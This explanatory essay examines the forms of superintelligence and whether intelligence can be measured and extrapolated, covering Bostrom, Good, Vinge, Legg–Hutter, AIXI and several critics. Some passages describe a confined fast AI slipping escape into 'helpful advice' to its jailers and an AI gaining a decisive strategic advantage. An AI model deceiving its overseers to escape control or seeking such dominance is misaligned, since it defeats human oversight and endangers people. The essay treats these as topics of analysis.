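# What a superhuman intelligence could do: the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence, and how far theory can predict their powers

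## Three forms of superintelligence and the argument built on them

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, and the program AlphaGo outdoes everyone at the board game Go, but neither qualifies, because neither can do much else. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so claims about what one could do rest on definitions, analogies and extrapolation, the oldest of which date from the early decades of computing.

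### Two early ideas

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964, printed in 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the money would probably buy ultraintelligence, but he gave no derivation for the factor of two.

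Good defined his machine by its results and left open what would make it better than a person. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two possibilities while discussing whether people could keep such a machine confined. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. Vinge called this kind of intelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a higher clock speed, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and suggested that the answer might change if the mind were first rewired. Vinge thought that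 most speculation of his day assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

### Bostrom's three forms

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished speed from quality and added a third form, collective superintelligence.

A *speed superintelligence* is a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a brain in enough detail to think as that brain did. Running at ten thousand times the brain's speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

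A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations are closer to this form than to the other two, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. His definition uses the early twenty-first century as its baseline. Measured against the Pleistocene, when the world had at most a thousandth of today's population, humanity might already come close to qualifying.

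A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Nobody has observed a mind above the human range, so Bostrom argues by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. None of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do, so something in the architecture of the human brain must account for much of the difference. A mind with an additional faculty that improved its thinking as much as complex language improves ours would be a quality superintelligence.

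The three forms are not sharply distinct. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* compares a better mind to a better baker, who may bake cakes faster, bake more of them or bake better ones. Its writer suspects that joining minds together is only a means to the other two improvements. Quality may also reduce to speed. In the LessWrong discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, the group's host points out that a human could in principle carry out the steps of any computation by hand, very slowly, and asks whether a quality superintelligence is then just a radically faster human. The worry is fair as a matter of definition, but in practice the human would die long before finishing, which is reason enough to keep the two forms separate.

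### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls what a system can do by itself its *direct reach*, and what it can do by first building other systems its *indirect reach*. Which form has the greatest direct reach depends on the task. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. A collective helps most when a job splits into parts that different workers can do and check separately, as in building a space shuttle, or calls for many perspectives. Quality helps with problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can verify a partial solution. Bostrom thinks quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable form, but he doubts that any definite ranking exists, since so much depends on how fast, numerous or clever the system is.

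Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A fast emulation could spend subjective centuries on AI research, and MegaEarth could assign millions of geniuses to it.

This equality of indirect reach shows little by itself. By the same reasoning, as Bostrom accepts, humanity already has the indirect reach of a superintelligence if it will one day build one. He also makes the stronger claim that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than we can create the first. That does not follow from the definitions. If it is true, proponents need to show only that the easiest form is feasible, and Vinge's fast but foolish dog does not undermine their case, since a fast human-like mind could build something wiser than itself. Otherwise, they have to argue for each form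 separately.

### What machines have that brains lack

Bostrom argues that these forms are possible because there are physical and organisational limits on brains that would not apply to software. Twelve years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gave a shorter list of six advantages, chosen because each grows as computers improve.

| Property | Bostrom's list | Genewein and colleagues |
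|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second; a processor runs through about 2 billion cycles | More computing power buys longer chains of reasoning, or more of them at once |
| Speed of internal signals | Nerve fibres manage at most 120 metres a second; optical links run at the speed of light | Not listed |
| Size | Skull and metabolism hold the brain to under 100 billion neurons; a computer can fill a warehouse | Not listed |
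| Data in and out | Engineers could add millions of sensors | Language models already take in several books in seconds |
| Memory | Human working memory holds four or five items | Far larger working memory; current systems memorise large parts of the internet |
| Durability | Processors do not tire within hours or decay within decades | A program can move to another computer, perhaps while running |
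| Copying | Any number of faithful copies, up to the limit of the hardware | Copies include what the system has learned, so operators can back up, pause and restart it |
| Shared memory | A billion copies could pool what each learned in the past hour | Identical copies can share even the raw signals from which they learn |
| Editing | Researchers can alter a part and see what happens | Not listed |
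| Common goals | Copies with one goal escape the conflicts of human groups | Not listed |
| New faculties | Built-in machinery for, say, engineering, as humans have for vision | Not listed |

Signal speed limits how large a system can be. If a signal must cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, then at 120 metres a second it can travel 0.6 metres each way. A spherical brain could therefore be at most 0.6 metres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Under the same time limit, an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

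These figures establish that there is room above the human level, but not that anyone can write a program that uses it. Raw speed looks like the smallest obstacle. Good expected computers to gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do an enormous number of things in parallel, because the remarkable part of human memory is recall, which is much harder than storage. Genewein and colleagues note in the brain's favour that analog computation could in principle use less energy. They also report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that humans form deep models of the world because so little information can pass in and out of their heads, and that machines without this bottleneck may never acquire such models. Training on human data seems to give machines some of our abstractions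 anyway, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough.

### A demanding definition

Bostrom's "vastly" leaves the threshold vague. Genewein and colleagues tie their notion loosely to the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable tasks. They then describe a contest in which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also finish sooner, for example in a tenth of the time. The contest fixes a date because better tools make humans more capable, and without a cut-off the experts could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

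The bar is high even by Bostrom's standards. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, so a single emulation would need to run at about 100,000 times human speed to match them in one year, even if it wasted nothing and could master every specialism involved. Bostrom's emulation, at ten thousand times human speed, would be too slow. The DeepMind paper allows that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a lesser kind of superintelligence. It also counts millions of instances running in parallel as one system, so its definition does not distinguish between Bostrom's forms.

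AI systems in late 2026 fall well short of this bar. Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a median human across most cognitive tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got the top score in November, 65, on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis. The index gives equal weight to tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The models' strengths remain uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

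### The argument and where people dispute it

Bostrom spreads his case over several chapters. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates it in seven premises and follows it all the way to a moral conclusion about how effective altruists should spend their money. The stretch that concerns power is shorter:

1. A system of at least one of the three forms is possible.
2. Such a system has greater problem-solving ability than any human or human organisation.
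3. That ability carries over to real-world tasks, such as inventing technology, running businesses and outmanoeuvring opponents.
4. The resulting lead over everyone else is large, and it lasts.
5. Therefore the holder of the lead, whether the system itself or the people who control it, gains a strategic advantage.

The strongest version of the conclusion involves a *decisive* strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

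Disputes about physical and computational limits affect premise 1, as do doubts about whether intelligence is a single quantity that a system could have much more of. Vinge took seriously some older, more sweeping objections, including the philosophical arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds. Another was a minority view at a 1992 workshop that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would stall at or near the human level, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They are also clear that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

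Each form of superintelligence faces a different objection to premise 2. On speed, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that pattern recognition depends on efficient and reliable retrieval from memory, and that speed as such is hard to relate to any advance in a program's intelligence. He may well be right, but premise 2 can survive this objection because an emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon gets more done than its human original, even if it is no cleverer.

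A more serious objection to numbers is that adding researchers may not produce more advances. Using a count from four lists, a participant in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose about as much. If total output stayed flat, MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins look much less impressive. The participant blamed organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot recognise or spread most of its findings. A physicist who had worked on graphene replied that the easy discoveries go first, and that each of his own experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The count fits both explanations. Machine copies that share memory might escape an organisational bottleneck, but they would face the harder experiments just as humans do.

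Whether better thinking improves forecasting, persuasion or the management of chaotic systems is a question about premise 3. Bostrom himself leaves room for doubt here, since he says that a collective superintelligence could solve nearly every kind of intellectual problem and still get a few of the most important things wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports a milder version of this problem in an existing model, finding that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted.

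The intelligence explosion belongs under premise 4, as does the question of how quickly one form of superintelligence would produce another. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so a machine that could design better machines might not set off an explosion, though Good thought it unquestionably would. Genewein and colleagues describe two competing exponential processes, in which AI speeds up research while research demands ever more effort, and they warn that the difference between the two growth rates is hard to measure early on. A lead also depends on how close the rivals are. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. Such short leads are evidence against premise 4 if progress continues as it does now, but they are much weaker evidence about a period in which the leading system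 does most of the research on its own successor.

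## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be extrapolated

Bostrom's argument requires a superintelligence to solve problems better than people do. Many writers also say how much better. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times human general intelligence, and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad (2024) cites both in *Against the singularity hypothesis* as examples of what believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

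Such claims require more than a ranking. "A hundred times as intelligent" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, like length or weight. Chalmers's comparison doesn't require a true zero, but it does require that a gap of a given size mean the same thing below the human level as above it. The definition of superintelligence requires neither a true zero nor equal gaps, because it compares the system with people one domain at a time.

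### IQ as a scale

To make an IQ test, psychologists give a set of problems to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98 percent of the population, not that they are 30 percent more intelligent than average. No score on the scale stands for zero intelligence, so one score can't be meaningfully divided by another, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Celsius degrees are at least equal in size, whereas the step from an IQ of 100 to 115 may not represent the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

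The IQ scale also has an upper limit, because it ranks people against each other. Among eight billion people, the top scorer would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, an IQ of roughly 195. A machine that beat everybody would rank first, and there is no higher rank. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, in a population where nobody is more than seven above it.

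The best evidence that IQ measures a single thing is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman named this correlation *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that *g* is compatible with intelligence having many components. The correlation was also found in humans, and machines need not show it. A program made of separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at everything else.

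### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on any human population. They started from ten definitions by psychologists and others, and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated simply as a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. How the rule works inside makes no difference.
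- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next. Chess is an environment, and so is any other task that a program can simulate.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
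- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\Upsilon$ is the agent's score.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting like this is needed because an average over infinitely many environments can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

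A toy case shows how the sum behaves. Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, an agent has two buttons and is always rewarded for pressing "up". In the second, it is rewarded whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real chess would take far more than ten bits to describe.

| Environment | Weight | Chess engine | Simple learner | Learner that remembers its last action |
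|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" pays (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Changing buttons pays (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chess (10 bits) | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.001** | **0.263** | **0.338** |

The order matches Legg and Hutter's reasoning about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below even a very basic learning program because it can only play chess.

A perfect agent would score 0.376 in this toy world. The learner with a memory scores 90 percent of that although it cannot play chess at all, and learning to play perfectly would add only 0.001. The full measure also gives little weight to complex environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in those at or below 100. Developing a drug or running a company surely takes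 more than 100 bits to describe, so two systems could differ enormously at such work and have nearly the same score.

The score also has a ceiling, which rules out most claims that one agent is many times as intelligent as another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With those weights, even a perfect agent would be less than twice as intelligent as a random one.

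### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The perfect agent has a name. Hutter had already defined AIXI, and he and Legg derived their score from that work. AIXI chooses its actions as follows:

1. Before it has observed anything, it gives each computable environment a prior probability based on the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Environments that made the observation likely gain, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
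3. It works through every possible course of future actions and responses, weighs the results by the current probabilities, and takes the first action of the best plan. Then it returns to step 2.

Suppose that only the two button worlds are possible, that the first press counts as a change, and that the prior odds are two to one that "up" is always rewarded. AIXI first presses "up", which is rewarded in both worlds. A second "up" then has a two-thirds chance of reward and "down" a one-third chance, so AIXI presses "up" again. If no reward comes, that rules out the world where "up" is always rewarded, and AIXI alternates from then on. AIXI needs no instruction to explore because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, its plan already credits an informative action with the later rewards that the information makes possible.

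AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Even the highest score therefore doesn't guarantee a result in any single case. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner has twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time, and hands each over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player says yes, but this time the questioner responds by shooting the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

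Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has this property when all computable environments are included, so it doesn't set AIXI apart. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others.

No computer can run AIXI. Step 1 requires the shortest program for each environment, and no general procedure can find it. Even with those programs, the planning in step 3 would take far too long. Programs that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed by the brute-force versions grows very rapidly for linear gains in intelligence. The score has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence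 Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

### Whose tasks count

A program's length depends on the computer it is written for. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a fixed interpreter, so changing machines shifts complexities by at most a constant number of bits. But the Legg–Hutter formula uses complexity as an exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose the reference machine has chess built in as a basic instruction, so that chess takes one bit and the button worlds take five and six. The chess engine now scores 0.5 and the learner with a memory scores 0.042. With no change to either program, the learner's measured intelligence has fallen from about 350 times the engine's to about a twelfth of it.

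Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later constructed a reference machine that gives much of the weight to a world where any agent that departs from some fixed routine never receives reward again. An AIXI built on that machine follows the routine as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, because it gives so much weight to the possibility that deviating would end all reward. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. On another specially constructed machine, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the maximum score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

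They also called these machines unnatural, and it is hard to imagine anyone seriously choosing one. But ruling them out requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has found one. The most notable attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, failed because the distribution it relied on does not exist. On any sensible machine, a mathematician would presumably still score higher than a mouse, but the size of the gap would depend on the machine.

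An environment's simplicity is a doubtful guide to its importance. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related complaint, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. They reply that narrowing the set of worlds introduces strong assumptions of its own.

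That answer is correct, but it also means that any ranking of minds across different tasks depends on someone's decision about how much each task matters. The "no free lunch" theorems of the mathematician David Wolpert state, roughly, that no method of searching for solutions beats any other when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter avoid this result because they give some problems more weight than others. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point with decision theory. A decision maker can discard any action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The best of the remaining actions differs from state to state, and there is no single optimal way to choose among them.

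### Efficiency with an upper bound

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence, as Thorstad summarises it, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one masters a new game after fifty rounds while the other needs five million, the first is far more intelligent on this account, even though both end up playing equally well.

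In a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet dismissed the idea of a future AI with "10,000 IQ" and called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He argued that raising intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because past a certain point further improvement is marginal. He accepted that clever people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, working memory and recall, but he thought people could get most of those advantages too by using external tools.

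Formal theory supports Chollet's view that there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn from data. The method AIXI uses to update its beliefs makes the fewest prediction errors possible, averaged over all computable environments. But the theory doesn't show how close humans are to that limit. Chollet's claim that we are near it is a conjecture that needs a different kind of evidence, including evidence on how much anyone could learn from the little data available.

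Small improvements can still matter when performance is already near the top. A worker who gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step job without error in about 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. The gain per step is less than one percentage point, which looks marginal on Chollet's ball, but it makes an unreliable worker fairly reliable.

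Smith is sympathetic to the bound. A year earlier he had suggested that humans may be close to the theoretical maximum at extracting patterns from sparse data, which would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only smart about everyday choices such as where to have lunch. He disagrees with Chollet about the external tools. Some regularities in nature, which Smith calls "cloud laws", may be too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Human language seems to follow such laws, since language models reproduce it even though linguists never captured it in simple rules. If much of physics or economics is like that, a group of people with ordinary computers could not match a machine that holds the whole pattern at once, because they would have to convey the pattern to one another in conversation. Smith offers this as a possibility, and language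 is his only clear example so far.

### Many dimensions, and people with tools

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people.

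Recent AI fits the view that abilities are uneven. Noahpinion reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, while long-distance trucking in the United States employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. Adoption and regulation explain much of the trucking figure, but few people would have predicted that AI would disprove the conjecture before it reduced trucking jobs.

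Kelly's conclusion is too strong. A system that beats the best human on every dimension anyone lists is clearly smarter than humans, and we can tell this without adding the dimensions together. His objection has force when the machine is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, because the overall verdict then depends on how we weight them. It also has force against claims that a machine is, for example, ten times smarter than a human, because such multiples require a common unit.

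Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds in their essay on AI as a normal technology, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that intelligence can be measured on a one-dimensional scale, particularly between species, and argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools. They hold that human intelligence cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum, because people can absorb new tools, including AI, into their own abilities. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

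That last comparison is partly true by construction, because people who have an AI system can always do what it recommends and so need never do worse than the system alone. The open question is whether the people add anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess they hardly do. Their claim is therefore best read as a prediction that few important tasks will turn out like chess, which has to be checked against evidence for each task. The claim also depends on the AI working in its users' interests. If the worry is that a system will work against its users, the relevant comparison is with people who do not have its help.

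Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty from the other direction, so they limit the experts in their contest to the technology of 2010. They also consider a definition that would extend the chess situation to everything, under which a system counts as superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They reject it because it may set the bar much higher, and because readers might think it means people have become useless, when people would still have to decide what was worth doing.

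The DeepMind authors reply that exact thresholds are unnecessary. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide to thought and say they do not mean it literally. If intelligence forms a continuum under some such measure, superintelligence need only lie significantly above the human level for them to discuss how AI might get from one to the other. They add that real systems may have uneven abilities even if the ideal measure is smooth.

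This seems adequate for their purpose, which is to map possible routes of progress. A continuum ranks agents and leaves room for more intelligent ones, but it doesn't measure the distances between them. Even the continuity depends on how environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which nearly all the weight falls on one environment where the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent failure, so no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

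### Thirty-three million times smarter

Because intelligence has no unit, people often use computing power as a proxy. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea that applies to machines. He does not extend this to very strong claims, such as the claim that machines became thirty-three million times more intelligent over fifty years. That figure comes from Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. At that rate, capacity doubles twenty-five times in fifty years, and $2^{25}$ is about 33.5 million.

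Thorstad asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for a claim of this size to be both true and useful to believers in an intelligence explosion. If it just means computing power, the claim is roughly true but doesn't show what the machines can do. If it means the ability to solve problems, the claim would be useful, but growth in hardware isn't enough to establish it.

How much ability has grown with fifty years of hardware improvement depends on how ability relates to computing power. If the two are proportional, ability has grown 33 million-fold. If each doubling of computing power adds an equal step, ability has risen by twenty-five steps, and whether that is a lot depends on the size of a step. Researchers who train large models often find a third pattern, in which error falls as a power of the computation used. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, a 33 million-fold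 increase in computation cuts the error to 42 percent of its starting value.

The same question applies to current forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or ten billion-fold in a decade if the trend held. They distinguish this from growth in intelligence, saying that capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between, and that no definitive answer is currently possible. They also note that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

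### What a predictive measure would need

To support predictions about concrete abilities, a measure would need a unit that does not depend on who else took the test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test has such a unit. The complexity measure in the Legg–Hutter approach is incomputable, so the C-Test grades letter puzzles with a version that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Continuing "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9, and continuing "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a difficulty of 14. Researchers have given the test to people, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test is passive, since the person taking it never has to act on a changing environment.

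Human working time is another candidate, since 200,000 person-years is twice the 100,000 in the DeepMind contest. But person-years measure the size of a job, and a mind that can do a job twice as large is not necessarily twice as intelligent. Person-years are also not interchangeable, because ten thousand people working for a year cannot always do what a hundred people do in a century.

The measure would also have to predict success at tasks that its makers did not use to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but that this was very little evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam relies heavily on the recall of legal knowledge. Benchmark stitching addresses part of the problem by putting the results of many tests on one scale, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for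 extrapolation. But it extrapolates test results, and someone still has to show that those results track useful work. Nobody can check that connection in advance above the human range, because no such system exists to be tested.

Finally, a forecaster would have to know the *returns to intelligence* for each task, meaning how much better thinking improves the result when everything else stays fixed. These returns differ widely. Better thinking wins more games of chess but does not improve a player's odds at a fair roulette wheel. Genewein and colleagues list the known limits that physics, logic and computation place on any superintelligence, but concede that the list does not easily settle whether one could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain. Even a trustworthy score for general intelligence would not settle these questions without separate evidence about how far better thinking would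 help with each problem.

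## Speed: what faster thinking gains and where the outside world holds it back

The returns to speed are easier to work out than the returns to intelligence as a whole, because speed has an agreed unit and intelligence in general does not. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than before does in one hour the thinking that used to take it a thousand. How much sooner it finishes a job depends mostly on how much of the job consists of thinking.

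### A thousand years in a working day

Bostrom gives two examples of fast emulations. The slower one could write a thesis in an afternoon. The faster one runs at a million times the brain's speed, and Bostrom says it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (quoted in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). At that speed, a thousand years of work, or about 8.77 million hours, would take about 8 hours and 46 minutes.

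| Time outside | At 10,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1 hour | 14 months | 114 years |
| 8 hours 46 minutes | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2,740 years |

To such a mind, the outside world seems to barely move. In Bostrom's example, a friend of the slower emulation drops a teacup, which takes several hours to fall to the carpet while the emulation orders a new one, does some scientific reading and takes a nap. His figure is somewhat too long, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or 75 minutes of the emulation's time.

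Thinking faster is most useful against a slow opponent. If defenders need an hour to notice a break-in on their network, an attacker thinking at 10,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 14 months to study it. In a negotiation, a two-second pause gives the same mind the equivalent of five and a half hours to prepare its next sentence. The slowness of the outside world doesn't hold the fast mind back in these cases, because its opponent is just as slow.

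In research, speed helps by fitting more thought into the same time, rather than by outpacing an opponent. A mathematician thinking at 10,000 times human speed could put about ten years of thought into a problem overnight, since mathematics needs little besides thought. Vinge's more general argument for large gains was that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, while natural selection has to try things out in the world. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster to leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals.

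Vinge guessed that a human mind that was sped up but not otherwise improved would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, though, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking time, enough to accomplish something before it burned out.

### Speeding up the agent or the environment

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, examines what changes when a mind runs faster. He considers an agent that acts on an environment and receives information back, and compares three cases.

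If an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, the interaction between them doesn't change. Emulated people who sped up along with their virtual world would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. People outside would seem slower to them, but not less intelligent.

If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per action. Hutter's example is a worker with very slow colleagues. If the colleagues became faster, the worker would get more done, and to the worker this would be the same as slowing down. The agent makes better-informed decisions until it has more information than it can process.

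If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. But it also gets fewer observations for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit here too, because anyone can do only so much with limited information, though he finds this limit much less clear than the other one.

Suppose a doctor that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human sends a blood sample to a laboratory that needs a day to grow the bacteria in it. That day gives the doctor the equivalent of 27 years to think. In the first few weeks of that time, it can review the patient's history, recall every similar case and plan a treatment for each possible outcome, but the remaining decades of thought can't reveal which bacterium is growing in the dish.

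A fast mind could avoid much of this waiting by staying away from the slow outside world. *Superintelligence 5* gives two of Bostrom's suggestions, that the mind might live in virtual surroundings or be very tiny. In Hutter's terms, this speeds up the environment along with the agent. It would help with any problem the mind could solve inside its virtual world, but information from the real world would arrive no sooner. Even computer networks would seem slow. If a distant server takes a tenth of a second to reply, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a wait of about 17 minutes, and one running at a million times human speed would experience about 28 hours.

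Extra thinking time also helps with some tasks more than others. Hutter points out that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. A chess program plays better moves when it examines more continuations, so a faster program plays better under a time limit. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to find, and a faster player only finds the same move sooner. Many programs for realistic learning problems are in between, improving for a while and then levelling off below the best possible result.

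### The fast dog

Vinge's question about the dog concerns minds whose abilities level off, however long they think. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of dog life would take less than nine hours, and Vinge doubted that they would produce any human insight. Running a mind $s$ times faster cuts the time it needs to solve a problem from $T$ to $T/s$, but doesn't help with a problem it would never solve. Hutter similarly observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs more intelligent than worms.

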